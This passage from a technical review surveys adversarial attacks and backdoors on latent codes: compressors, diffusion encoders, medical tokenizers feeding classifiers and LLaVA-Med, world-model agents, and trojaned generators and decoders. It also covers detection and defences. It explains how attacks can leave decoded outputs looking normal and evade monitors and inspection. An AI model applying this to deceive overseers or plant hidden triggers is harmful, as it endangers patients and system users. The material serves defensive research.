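Kuzina and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, obtained less noticeable changes. They measured similarity with MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. A successful attack keeps this similarity high between the original and altered inputs but low between their reconstructions. They also measured how far the latent code moved.

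These measures can disagree. A β-VAE multiplies the divergence term of the VAE loss by a factor β. When Kuzina and colleagues raised β, attacks on pictures of clothing moved the code less, which suggests a more robust encoder. Yet the altered inputs still decoded to pictures closer to the target than to the original, and they looked no more distorted. Measuring only the movement of the code would therefore have made the model seem more robust than it was.

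They also attacked NVAE, a much deeper VAE with many layers of codes, using 45 pairs of faces. In one setting, the altered input had a similarity of 0.97 to the original input, but its reconstruction had a similarity of only 0.25 to the original's reconstruction and 0.65 to the target's. So a better generator was not necessarily safer. They did not test whether people could see the changes, and a similarity of 0.65 is well short of a perfect copy of the target.

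### Full-size photographs

Learned image compressors are now the closest systems to the one Kos and colleagues imagined. The review *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* lists attacks that distort their output, inflate their files or plant backdoors in them. *Control Your View* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the first stable attack that replaces an entire high-resolution picture. Earlier attacks on such compressors had replaced whole pictures only at sizes up to 28 × 28 pixels. In the paper's version of the scenario, neither the sender nor the receiver knows about the manipulation.

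Making the decoder show a different picture is hard because a good compressor returns almost exactly what it receives. A slightly altered photograph normally decodes to the same slightly altered photograph. The attacker has to find one of the rare inputs for which the compressor greatly amplifies small changes, and then search nearby for a change that produces the target picture.

Liang and colleagues attacked four compressors with 22 photographs of 768 × 512 or 512 × 768 pixels, using two other photographs as targets. When they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 10% of its range, the decoded pictures had an average PSNR of 18.3 to 23.2 decibels against the targets, depending on the compressor. PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and these two figures correspond to typical errors of about 12% and 7% of the range, respectively. The printed examples are recognisable but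 imperfect copies of the target. Nobody tested whether senders would overlook the changes or whether receivers would accept the results as ordinary photographs.

The attack also left evidence outside both pictures:

| Compressor | Bits per pixel, clean | Bits per pixel, attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.720 | 4.612 | 6 times |
| DCAE | 0.106 | 0.986 | 9 times |
| LALIC | 0.111 | 2.615 | 24 times |

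The fourth compressor, HiFi-VRIC, did not finish encoding an attacked picture within five minutes. People using a compressor to save bandwidth would probably notice files this large, and a program could easily flag them. File size would not reveal the attack in a system whose codes all have the same size, such as a typical VAE. The computing required may also deter attackers, since Liang and colleagues say that attacking a single picture can take nearly as much as training a small model.

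In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) altered one picture until it compressed to exactly the same file as a different picture, a match that the code attack only approximates. The receiver gets a genuine file of the second picture, with a normal size and a normal output, so testing the file or the output would not reveal the attack. A digital signature on the file would be equally valid for both pictures.

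The attack worked best under heavy compression, which discards more of the picture. With two related compressors, Madden and colleagues succeeded every time at the three lowest quality settings, and in 32% to 94% of attempts at the fourth, depending on the dataset. With a more elaborate compressor, they succeeded in 5% to 33% of attempts at the lowest setting and never from the third setting upwards. They produced no matches from the fifth setting upwards or with ordinary JPEG.

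The sender has the best chance of noticing the attack in this case. Madden and colleagues set no limit on the changes to the input, and the altered pictures looked like noisy versions of the originals, with an average MS-SSIM of 0.71 to 0.75. Running part of the compressor at lower numerical precision stopped the attack completely, but they did not report testing this defence against an attack redesigned to overcome it.

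### The encoder in latent diffusion

Stable Diffusion generates or edits codes with a denoising network called a U-Net, which sits between its encoder and decoder. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) identifies the encoder as the vulnerable component and describes the U-Net as "extremely robust".

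Their evidence comes from attacks on fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a few pictures of a particular person or style. Attacks normally alter the pictures and can exploit the encoder's sensitivity. Yang and colleagues instead altered the codes directly, bypassing the encoder. The altered codes decoded to pictures with an unexpected change of style, and the fine-tuned model produced similar pictures, without the heavy damage that attacks through the encoder cause. This small experiment with one family of attacks supports the claim that attacks succeed mainly through the encoder, but it doesn't prove that the U-Net would resist an attack designed specifically for it.

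The owners of pictures often exploit this weakness themselves. A protective perturbation is a small change that an artist or photographer adds to a picture before publishing it, so that attempts to edit it or imitate its style give bad results. Yang and colleagues describe Glaze, which protects artworks by attacking Stable Diffusion's encoder, and PhotoGuard, which targets both the encoder and the U-Net to prevent unauthorised editing. *CAT* (2025) compared nine such methods, each limited to changing a pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. All nine moved the latent code further than random noise of the same strength.

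An artist who adds a protective perturbation wants the imitator's output to be visibly ruined, so its success is little evidence of whether an attacker could escape notice. To deceive a viewer, an attacker would have to move the code to a particular place where the decoder produces a plausible picture, which Kos and colleagues showed is harder than causing an error. Protective perturbations do show that small changes to an input can move the code a long way in widely used systems.

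Imitators can try to remove the protection by purification, in which they add noise to the picture and then use a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. According to *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), a perturbation may also depend on one particular encoder, so imitators can get around it by using another version or a retrained one. Similarly, an attacker who prepares a malicious substitution for the wrong encoder may achieve nothing. When Madden and colleagues tested their matching pictures on other compressors, between 89.9% and 96.7% still matched on the closely related model, but none did on the more elaborate one.

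However, retraining does not always defeat the protection. *VOID* (2026) describes a test in which the imitator knew about the perturbation and retrained the encoder, decoder and U-Net together, which used about 79 gigabytes of graphics memory. The edited pictures were still severely blurred.

Developers have begun to make encoders less sensitive. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), for example, retrains Stable Diffusion's encoder and leaves the decoder unchanged. Work on tokenizers started later, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) is presented as the first known study of their robustness to altered inputs.

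## Can the decoded output look right while a model that reads the code goes wrong?

So far, the attacker has mostly tried to make the decoder show something false. But when a downstream model reads the latent code directly, an attacker can instead target that model's diagnosis or movement. The decoded image plays no part in the model's decision.

Some attacks mislead a model that reads the code but leave the decoded output looking right. In a 2026 test on medical images, tiny changes to the input ruined the diagnoses of a classifier that read the codes, while another classifier could still diagnose the decoded images almost as well as before. The effect was severe for only one of the four tokenizers tested, and stronger attacks also damaged the decoded images. Attacks on agents that plan over latent codes are also very effective, but there is much less evidence about what a decoder would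 have shown.

### A code with two numbers

A hypothetical system compresses a photograph of a skin lesion into two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The decoder uses only z₁, which sets how dark the lesion is. A classifier reads both numbers and reports cancer if their sum is above 1.

A harmless lesion has the code (0.4, 0.2), which sums to 0.6. If an attacker changes the code to (0.4, 0.9), the sum rises to 1.3 and the classifier reports cancer, but the decoder still produces exactly the same picture. Someone with the original photograph could have spotted an altered smile, but they couldn't detect this attack by comparing pictures because it doesn't change the output.

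Training a VAE only for reconstruction discourages it from storing information its decoder ignores, because the divergence term penalises any information in the code. But a real decoder can respond strongly to some changes in the code and weakly to others, and some tokenizers must also produce codes useful for recognising what is in a picture.

The decoder's Jacobian, J, describes how strongly it responds. It is a matrix with a row for each pixel value and a column for each number in the code, and each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes with that number. For a small change δ in the code z,

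$$D(z+\delta) \approx D(z) + J\delta$$

In the invented system, the second column of J is all zeros. Real decoders may have no such column, but a combination of changes to the code can still nearly cancel out in the picture.

For any J, one can choose perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the code so that a step of length 1 along vᵢ changes the picture by a length sᵢ, and the changes from different directions are perpendicular too. Suppose a checker notices any change in the picture longer than τ. Write the attacker's change as δ = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and let gᵢ be the rate at which the classifier's score rises along vᵢ. The picture changes by the square root of Σ sᵢ²aᵢ², and the score changes by Σ aᵢgᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most the attacker can add to the score without the checker noticing is

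$$\tau\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{s_i^2}}$$

Suppose the invented decoder does respond to z₂, but weakly, with s₁ = 10 and s₂ = 0.1. The classifier weights both numbers equally, so g₁ = g₂ = 1, and the attacker needs to raise the score by just over 0.4. With τ = 1, the limit is about 10, far more than the attacker needs. If the classifier ignored z₂, the limit would be only 0.1 and the attack would fail. The attacker therefore needs a direction that matters to the classifier and hardly matters to the decoder. (The formula is only reliable for small steps, because the Jacobian changes from one code to another.)

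The argument by Zhang, Shao and colleagues about smooth decoders doesn't help here, because their G only limits how much the picture can change. A hidden attack depends on the smallest sᵢ, and making a decoder less sensitive overall can make these attacks harder to see.

### Medical images by two routes

The closest thing to a real test of this argument comes from Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. They attacked four public tokenizers:

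- LlamaGen VQ-16, which has a single learned codebook, like the VQ-VAE;
- UniTok, which uses eight codebooks side by side;
- MedITok, which has the same design as UniTok but learned from medical images;
- FSQ, which has no learned codebook and rounds each number to fixed levels.

The pictures were chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), photographs of the retina (with or without diabetic damage that needs referral) and close-ups of skin lesions (malignant or benign). There were 256 of each type, half from each class. On the reconstruction path, the decoder turned the code back into a picture, which an image classifier then diagnosed. On the token path, a linear classifier made the diagnosis directly from the code.

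Loughzali and colleagues scored both paths by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0.

The attacker changes only the input picture. The label-free attack uses the tokenizer's public weights and needs neither the diagnosis nor access to any classifier. It pushes the vector at each position across the boundary where its token changes, then as far past it as possible. The supervised attack uses the correct diagnosis and the image classifier to make the classifier misdiagnose the reconstruction.

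The table gives averages over the three types of picture with a limit of 2/255 on the change to each pixel value. (The paper describes its scale in two ways, so this is either one or two brightness levels out of 255.)

| Tokenizer | Reconstruction path: clean | Label-free attack | Supervised attack | Token path: clean | Label-free attack | Supervised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.901 | 0.005 | 0.863 | 0.836 | 0.762 |
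| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.921 | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.923 | 0.000 | 0.919 | 0.239 | 0.744 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.000 | 0.855 | 0.769 | 0.780 |

With MedITok, the label-free attack cut the token-path AUC from 0.919 to 0.239, so the classifier ranked the healthy case above the diseased one in about three out of four pairs. The reconstruction-path AUC fell only from 0.954 to 0.923, so most of the signs of disease were still in the decoded images.

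Loughzali and colleagues call this path-dependence and report that the supervised attack does the reverse. That description fits MedITok fairly well, although the supervised attack also reduced its token-path AUC, to 0.744. It doesn't fit VQ-16, where the supervised attack did more damage than the label-free one on both paths.

The decoder may not explain the whole gap, because the two paths also use different classifiers, a linear one for the codes and a trained image network for the pictures. But linear classifiers are not always this fragile, since the one for VQ-16 lost only 0.027.

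MedITok had the best token-path AUC without an attack and the worst under attack, so its medical training data didn't make it robust. Loughzali and colleagues caution, though, that its training may differ from UniTok's in other ways.

A model that reads the decoded picture may also go wrong without anyone seeing why. In a reference test that bypassed the tokenizers, tiny changes to the pictures reduced the image classifiers' AUC to 0.00 at every attack strength. The supervised attack may leave changes as small in the reconstruction. Loughzali and colleagues measured image quality only for the label-free attacks, so we don't know whether a person could see the supervised attack's effect.

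They also ran a control that stops pushing a vector as soon as its token changes. On MedITok, it changed 99.3% of the tokens, compared with 98.6% for the full attack, but moved the vectors less than half as far. The token-path AUC stayed at 0.868 and the reconstruction-path AUC at 0.951. Nearly every token can therefore change with little effect on the diagnosis or the picture, so the number of changed tokens would be a poor measure of harm. VQ-16 and UniTok showed the same pattern. With FSQ, the control and the full attack moved the vectors about equally far and did about the same damage to the token path.

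### When the picture starts to suffer

The next table shows how MedITok's results changed with the strength of the label-free attack. The values were calculated from the published figures for the three types of picture. PSNR (higher is better) and LPIPS (lower is better) compare the decoded picture with the original input.

| Limit on the change | Token-path AUC | Reconstruction-path AUC | PSNR (decibels) | LPIPS |
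|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.919 | 0.954 | 32.8 | 0.04 |
| 1/255 | 0.601 | 0.943 | 32.4 | 0.05 |
| 2/255 | 0.239 | 0.923 | 29.7 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 0.126 | 0.805 | 23.7 | 0.25 |
| 8/255 | 0.097 | 0.704 | 20.0 | 0.47 |

At 1/255, the token-path classifier was not much better than guessing, yet the decoded pictures were almost as close to the originals as without an attack. At 2/255, the squared error in the pictures roughly doubled. At 8/255, the typical error was about 10% of the brightness range, compared with about 2% without an attack, and even the image classifier performed poorly.

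Inspecting the output would therefore have a good chance of catching the strongest attacks. But an attacker gains little by going beyond 2/255, which already does most of the harm to the token path. At 2/255, someone with the original picture might measure the extra error, but would need to know how much error the tokenizer normally introduces.

No clinician judged the reconstructions. The image classifier's AUC shows that a program could still find the signs of disease, but not whether a radiologist would notice an odd texture that the classifier ignores. The samples were also small, and Loughzali and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 128 images in each class, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of nearly 0.02 by a common approximation. Chance could account for some of the small differences between tokenizers, but not for a fall from 0.919 to 0.239.

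### A model that answers questions about scans

LLaVA-Med is a medical vision-language model that reads pictures through MedITok's encoder and answers questions about them. Loughzali and colleagues applied the label-free attack to 20 pictures of each type, without using the questions, the answers or the language model's gradients.

They first asked what type of image each picture was or which part of the body it showed. Without an attack, LLaVA-Med answered 99 of these picture-question pairs correctly. Under attack, it got 59% of them right at a strength of 2/255, 13% at 4/255 and 1% at 8/255. Random changes of the same strength left at least 98% correct, so the strength of the change alone doesn't explain the failures. The number of changed tokens alone doesn't explain them either, since the control attack left at least 96% correct.

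The diagnoses were already unreliable at 2/255. LLaVA-Med had correctly assessed 17 retinas for diabetic damage, but under attack it got 10 wrong, missing the disease in 4 of 10 diseased retinas and reporting it in 6 of 7 healthy ones. It had also correctly assessed 16 skin lesions, but under attack it called all 6 malignant ones benign and 1 of the 10 benign ones malignant. These samples are too small to give reliable error rates. Loughzali and colleagues left out the pneumonia question because the model answered "no" to every X-ray even without an attack.

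Some errors would make any user suspicious. At 8/255, for example, LLaVA-Med described a photograph of a retina as an abdomen with a liver. But a false report that a lesion is benign would not raise the same suspicion. LLaVA-Med takes the code and produces only text, so decoding the picture would be an extra step. MedITok's results suggest that at 2/255 the decoded picture would look much as it should.

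### Six defences

Loughzali and colleagues then tested six defences on the four tokenizers, but not on LLaVA-Med. The attack was the label-free one at 8/255. These are the results for MedITok:

| Defence | Reconstruction-path AUC | Token-path AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.697 | 0.104 |
| Random noise added to the input | 0.889 | 0.828 |
| Noise added before the choice of token, with a majority vote | 0.719 | 0.105 |
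| Encoder fine-tuning | 0.720 | 0.125 |
| Decoder fine-tuning | 0.869 | 0.104 |
| Encoder and decoder fine-tuning | 0.870 | 0.125 |

The sixth defence added the majority vote to encoder fine-tuning, which changed the token-path AUC by at most 0.013. Noise on the input worked best on the token path, where it raised UniTok's AUC from 0.409 to 0.835, but it did almost nothing for VQ-16 and FSQ.

Decoder fine-tuning trains the decoder to produce good pictures even from attacked codes. It raised the average PSNR for MedITok from 20 to 28 decibels, but the token-path AUC stayed at 0.104 because fine-tuning did not change the codes. Anyone inspecting the output would see a better picture, even though the model reading the codes was no more accurate than before. A defence that repairs only the picture can therefore make an attack harder to notice.

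The table also makes some of the defences look stronger than they would be against an adaptive attacker, who would design the attack around them. Choosing the nearest codebook entry gives an attacker no useful gradient, but a standard workaround treats that step as if the gradient passed straight through. Loughzali and colleagues used this workaround to reduce the reconstruction-path AUC of all three fine-tuning defences in the table to about zero, from original values of 0.858 to 0.996. FSQ was a partial exception, with values from 0.014 to 0.781 on retinas and skin lesions.

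Encoder fine-tuning adapts a method for general-purpose tokenizers. It worked against the type of attack it had trained on, with an average AUC of 0.800 to 0.915, but failed against a different type. The majority vote failed completely against the supervised attack, with an AUC of 0.000 on every tokenizer. It mathematically guarantees that its answer will not change within a calculated distance, but that answer can still be wrong. On FSQ, it certified its answers for at least 98% of the X-rays and retinal images, but its accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

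Loughzali and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the noise defence, the only defence that helped MedITok's token path much. Until someone tries one, 0.828 is best read as a result against an attacker who doesn't know about the noise.

### Agents that act on the code

A world model predicts how a scene will change when an agent takes a particular action. Many agents make these predictions as latent codes, because they don't need a picture and decoding one at every step would be slow.

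In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four Dreamer-family agents on 20 simulated tasks, such as closing a window with a robot arm or balancing a pole. The standard Dreamer trains its encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the camera picture, while the other three use different training objectives. All four choose actions based on the code.

The attacks changed the camera pictures with one of five aims:

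- to change the agent's choice of action;
- to make that choice more random;
- to lower the agent's estimate of how well things are going;
- to move the code as far as possible;
- to make the code conflict with what the agent had predicted.

The benchmark scores an agent by the area under the curve of its performance against attack strength, where 1 means full performance at every strength. This score is unrelated to the diagnostic AUC. R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents on average, scored 0.87 on the robot-arm tasks under random noise and 0.47 to 0.65 under the five attacks. On the other tasks, which include balancing and walking, it scored 0.82 under noise and 0.35 to 0.42 under attack.

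Attacks that aimed to move the code as far as possible did the most damage in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Aiming to lower the agent's estimate of how well things were going did the most damage in 32, and aiming to make its actions more random did the most in 28. This fits the argument that a shorter move along a direction that matters to the decision can do more harm than a longer move along one that doesn't.

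In ARB4WM, Zhang and colleagues write the effect of a small change δ in the camera picture as a product of Jacobians:

$$\Delta u \approx J_H\, J_F\, J_E\, \delta$$

Here J_E, J_F and J_H are the Jacobians of the encoder, the update of the agent's memory, and the part that outputs u, which is an action or an estimate of success. If the agent has a decoder, replacing J_H in the product with the decoder's Jacobian gives the change in the decoded picture. The change in u and the change in the picture need not both be large at once.

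However, the benchmark measures only the effect on the agent. It includes maps of which parts of the camera picture influence the action but no decoded frames, so we can't tell from it whether the standard Dreamer's decoder would have shown the attack. The changes were also larger than the medical ones. In the timing tests, the limit went up to 0.12, or about 31 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which a person might well notice in the camera picture.

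In those timing tests, attacks on the first half of a task generally did more damage than attacks on the second half. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the agent's memory, which can stay wrong after the camera picture is clean again. That would be another difficulty for anyone checking an agent's inputs or outputs. Their explanation is plausible, but an early mistake also leaves a robot in a worse position, which could also explain the difference. JPEG compression and smoothing of the camera pictures recovered some of the lost performance, but less when the attacker accounted for them.

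### A false goal for LeWorldModel

The attack in Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, needs only one altered picture. Their target, LeWorldModel, is a world model without a decoder. Its encoder turns each picture into 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates how these numbers will change with each action. To plan, it encodes the current camera picture and a picture of the goal, then searches for the actions a₁ to a_H that minimise

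$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

where ẑ_H is the predicted code after those actions and z_g is the code of the goal picture. If z_g is wrong, the planner will work towards the wrong goal.

In the main test, an agent has to push a T-shaped block to the position shown in the goal picture. Bhosikar and colleagues rendered the same scene with the block somewhere else and encoded it. They adjusted the real goal picture, changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255, until its code was close to the false scene's code. The altered picture still appears to show the block in the right place.

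Across 300 attempts, the planner's success rate fell from 87.0% to 32.3%. At a limit of 8 levels it fell to 21.3%, close to the 18.3% when the planner was given a picture of the false goal. The block also finished nearer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of attempts at that limit, so the attack often steered the planner toward the false goal rather than just making it fail. Random noise of 8 levels had no effect.

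The same attack with a limit of 4 levels reduced success from 86.0% to 38.4% in a navigation task, from 61.2% to 29.6% with a jointed arm, and from 70.0% to 53.6% when a robot had to move a cube. The fall was smaller with the cube because in 73% of those attempts it was already close enough to its goal at the start.

LeWorldModel has a built-in monitor called surprise, which measures the difference between the code the model predicted for the next camera picture and the code it received. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, surprise detected every attack on a single camera picture. When Bhosikar and colleagues altered all the camera pictures consistently, by up to 4 levels, it detected 57% of the attacks. It can't detect an altered goal picture, because the model never predicts the goal.

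The attack requires the encoder's weights and a way to render the false scene. Bhosikar and colleagues worked with digital pictures, not with objects in front of a real camera.

### Without a decoder

Inspecting decoded pictures is impossible for a model like LeWorldModel. An observer can watch the robot, but by the time the block is in the wrong place, the attack has succeeded.

Researchers instead use probes, small models that read a few facts from the code. Bhosikar and colleagues trained one to estimate the block's position. On pictures attacked with a limit of 4 levels, its estimate was closer to the false position than the true one in 73% of scenes.

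A developer could also train a decoder for such a model afterwards. In the goal-picture attack, the decoder would probably draw the block in the false position, as in the code attack by Kos and colleagues. The decoded picture would be plausible but not faithful, so comparing it with the goal picture would expose the attack. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) proves that if pictures of two different scenes have the same code, no predictor can be right about both. The same reasoning applies to decoders.

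An attack on Cosmos 3, a large world model that generates video frames, gave some evidence that the output can look right while the model goes wrong. The attack changed the input by at most 4/255 and made the model start from a false position of the robot. A separate network then estimated the robot's position from the generated frames, and its average error rose from 0.73 to 1.34 in standardised units. The false position had reached the output, but a viewer would need to know the true position to recognise it as false.

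Another of their attacks may be harder to see. It leaves the model's starting point roughly correct but makes the predictor predict the opposite effect for each action. On LeWorldModel's block-pushing task, with a limit of 8/255, the predicted movements scored 0.82 on a scale from −1 for unchanged to 1 for completely reversed. In planning, another model's success rate fell considerably on a navigation task, but results on block pushing were much more stable. A decoder added to LeWorldModel might draw the current scene correctly under this attack, because the error is in the prediction of what happens next. Decoding the predicted scenes as well could expose the attack, if the viewer knew which action each prediction was for.

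## What if the encoder, decoder or downstream model was altered beforehand?

Someone who supplies the model can alter it once, before anyone uses it, instead of altering each picture or code. Researchers have altered generators, decoders, encoders and world models in this way, and in most cases a person looking at ordinary outputs would have seen nothing wrong. Checks that use the weights find some of these alterations and miss others. Researchers have proved that no practical check of the weights can succeed for certain simple classifiers, provided some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

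### A generator with a hidden picture

*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) considers companies that download a trained generator because training one themselves is too expensive. Its main example is StyleGAN, which produces faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels and takes about 41 days to train on a single high-end graphics processor. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), so its generator was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Like a decoder, the generator turns a latent code into a picture, but the code is drawn at random.

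The attacker wants the generator to produce ordinary pictures from ordinary codes and a chosen picture from a trigger code. After delivery, the attacker may control the codes, know the random number generator's seed, or have no influence. Rawat and colleagues argue that even an attacker with no influence after delivery can do harm, because a company that learns its generator could have produced illegal pictures may have to withdraw everything it built with that generator.

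They compared several ways of altering a generator:

- Data poisoning adds the attacker's picture to the training data. It worked badly, because the attacker's picture had to make up at least 10% of the data, which destabilised training and made the attack easy to notice.
- A bypass attaches a second generator and switches to it when the trigger arrives.
- Training from scratch with an extra objective teaches the generator the hidden picture along with the ordinary ones.
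- Retraining adds the hidden picture to a generator that somebody else has already trained.
- Expansion adds new units to a finished generator and trains only those.

The bypass leaves every ordinary output unchanged, so inspecting ordinary outputs can't reveal it. The extra branch is easy to see in the network's structure, but a customer who uses the generator through an online service can't examine that structure.

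To test the last three methods, Rawat and colleagues hid a cartoon devil's face in generators of handwritten digits and of small CIFAR-10 photographs, and in the decoder of a digit VAE. They drew a million outputs from each model and measured how close the nearest one came to the face. They also used each model's weights to search for the latent code whose output came closest. The table gives the squared difference from the face for the digit models, so a value near zero means the check found it.

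| Model | GAN: nearest of a million | GAN: search | VAE decoder: nearest of a million | VAE decoder: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 821 | 1,757 | 961 |
| Trained from scratch | 882 | 0.10 | 1,792 | 0.37 |
| Retrained | 1,814 | 0.002 | 1,760 | 0.03 |
| Expanded | 1,814 | 816 | 1,757 | 0.02 |

None of the million outputs looked like the devil for any model. For the retrained and expanded models, the distance from the devil to the nearest output was within 1% of the clean model's, so inspecting the outputs would not have revealed the attack. Training from scratch left more of a trace in the digit GAN, but not a recognisable devil.

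The search did much better, finding the devil in every altered model except the expanded GANs, where Rawat and colleagues suspect that the added units gave it too little gradient to follow. They call the search a form of output inspection, but it requires the model's weights, so someone who sees only the outputs can't run it. The searcher also knew what the devil looked like. A defender without that knowledge could search for outputs unlike the training pictures, but these figures don't measure how well that works.

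The expanded digit and CIFAR-10 models had a different weakness, since their added layers contained telltale blocks of zeros. Rawat and colleagues left no such blocks when they hid a stop sign in StyleGAN. The attack took less than a day on one graphics processor, made the model about 18% larger, and changed ordinary faces by just over 2% per pixel on average. The new weights looked normal, and they concluded that a search seemed to be the only way to find the stop sign.

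### How many outputs would an inspector need?

If a hidden picture appears with probability p in each random draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the trigger comes up once in a million draws. Then 100,000 outputs give a chance of about 10%, and a million outputs give 63%. For a chance of 95%, the inspector needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

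or about three million. The same formula limits what an inspector can conclude from finding nothing. After a million ordinary outputs, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the hidden picture appears less than about three times in a million.

This assumes that the inspector recognises the hidden picture every time. An inspector who misses it half the time needs six million outputs. Looking at three million pictures at one per second takes 35 days without a break. A program would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged one clean picture in a thousand, somebody would have to check 3,000 false alarms.

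Inspecting three million outputs may be feasible, but the attacker can make the trigger much rarer. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, a hidden picture appears only when every number in the code is positive. With 128 numbers, the probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the inspector would need about 10³⁹ outputs.

They also prove that the probability of seeing a suspicious output is greater than zero if the trigger lies among the codes that the generator normally receives, the hidden picture differs from all ordinary ones by some minimum amount, and the generator is continuous. Continuity ensures that codes very close to the trigger decode to something very close to the hidden picture. But the proof gives no minimum for the probability, so it doesn't help an inspector decide how many outputs to check.

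A trigger can be very rare and still work if the attacker can supply the trigger code. An attacker who relies on chance needs a trigger common enough to come up while the victim is using the generator, which also makes it easier to detect. A company that generates ten million pictures would produce a one-in-a-million trigger about ten times, and could find it by inspecting a fraction of its output.

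### Searching for triggers in newer models

Most image generators now use diffusion, and researchers have proposed many ways to detect backdoors in them. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) proposes one based on the noise that a model predicts over time, and cites at least six others from 2024 and 2025. One of those, UFID, examines suspicious inputs without needing the model's weights.

Another approach, trigger inversion, reconstructs a possible trigger from the model and then checks what it does. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes testing one such method, ELIJAH, against a new backdoor. ELIJAH often recovered a trigger, but it had to search separately for each class of picture and then generate 512 pictures for each trigger it recovered. Many of those pictures showed the hidden behaviour only weakly or ambiguously. If a model had 1,000 classes and the search recovered one trigger for each, someone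 would have to inspect 512,000 pictures. That is still much better than waiting for a very rare trigger to come up by chance, but a person has to recognise the hidden behaviour in the pictures.

For downstream models, the largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme that challenged teams to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. In two rounds on object detectors, a team from Purdue reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93. The method had more difficulty when several triggers led to the same label or when the trigger looked like ordinary data, and an attacker can arrange either of these.

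### A decoder that misleads the classifier behind it

Some systems run a classifier on decoded pictures, for example when sensors compress their pictures before sending them. In *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) replaced the decoder in such a system and left the encoder and classifier unchanged. They trained the malicious decoder to produce pictures that were close to the originals but that the classifier would mislabel.

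They trained ten decoders for handwritten digits and ten for CIFAR-10, each targeting a different label. They tested the decoders on 1,000 pictures from each dataset, all of which the classifier labelled correctly both before encoding and after decoding by an unaltered decoder, so ordinary reconstruction errors can't explain the wrong labels. The table gives the average share of pictures that received the attacker's label, with the results for the worst and best decoders in brackets.

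| Weights the attacker knew | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and encoder | 97.6% (96.1–99.2%) | 99.6% (99.0–100%) |
| Classifier only | 97.9% (95.7–99.3%) | 99.7% (98.7–100%) |
| Encoder only | 38.2% (17.8–61.5%) | 58.6% (31.1–90.0%) |
| Neither | 37.6% (15.7–56.4%) | 58.1% (24.8–90.0%) |

Knowing the classifier made a large difference. Attackers gained almost nothing from knowing the encoder's weights, because they could match their decoder to the encoder by sending it pictures and seeing the codes.

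Wang and colleagues printed ten random examples from each dataset. The digits remained recognisable. The CIFAR-10 pictures were blurry, but so were the unaltered VAE's reconstructions. A receiver used to blurry pictures would therefore have little reason to suspect the decoder. Nobody tested whether people could tell the two kinds of reconstruction apart, so the evidence that the attack is hard to notice is weaker than the evidence that it produces wrong labels.

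The receiver doesn't have the original, so it can't compare the classifier's label for the original with its label for the decoded output. With a trusted copy of the decoder, however, it could decode the same code with both decoders and compare the labels for the two outputs. Signing the model file would expose a decoder that an intruder had swapped, but not one that its maker had altered.

A person who saw both the pictures and the labels would probably notice something wrong sooner, because these decoders tamper with every picture and a successful one makes the classifier give nearly all of them the same label. A decoder that tampered with pictures only in response to a rare trigger would avoid this pattern, and Wang and colleagues mention backdoored generative models as a way to make the attack stealthier.

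Inspecting generated pictures can miss an altered encoder, because generation does not use the encoder. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* that an altered encoder can defeat checks for the hidden watermarks that identify AI-generated pictures, without changing the generated pictures. Among decoded pictures, only reconstructions can reveal anything about the encoder, and they will also look normal if none of the test pictures contains the trigger.

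### World models that pass their tests

A downstream user can train a controller entirely on clean data and still end up with one that an attacker can direct. In the experiments in *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only the world model that the user downloads. The user chooses the task, the training data and the controller, and never sees the trigger before deployment.

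The attacker alters the world model so that it encodes camera images containing a trigger into a chosen region of its latent space. The attacker also alters the model's predictions in that region so that one particular action looks best. The controller then picks that action through its normal search for the best action. In most of the tests, the trigger was a red patch in the image.

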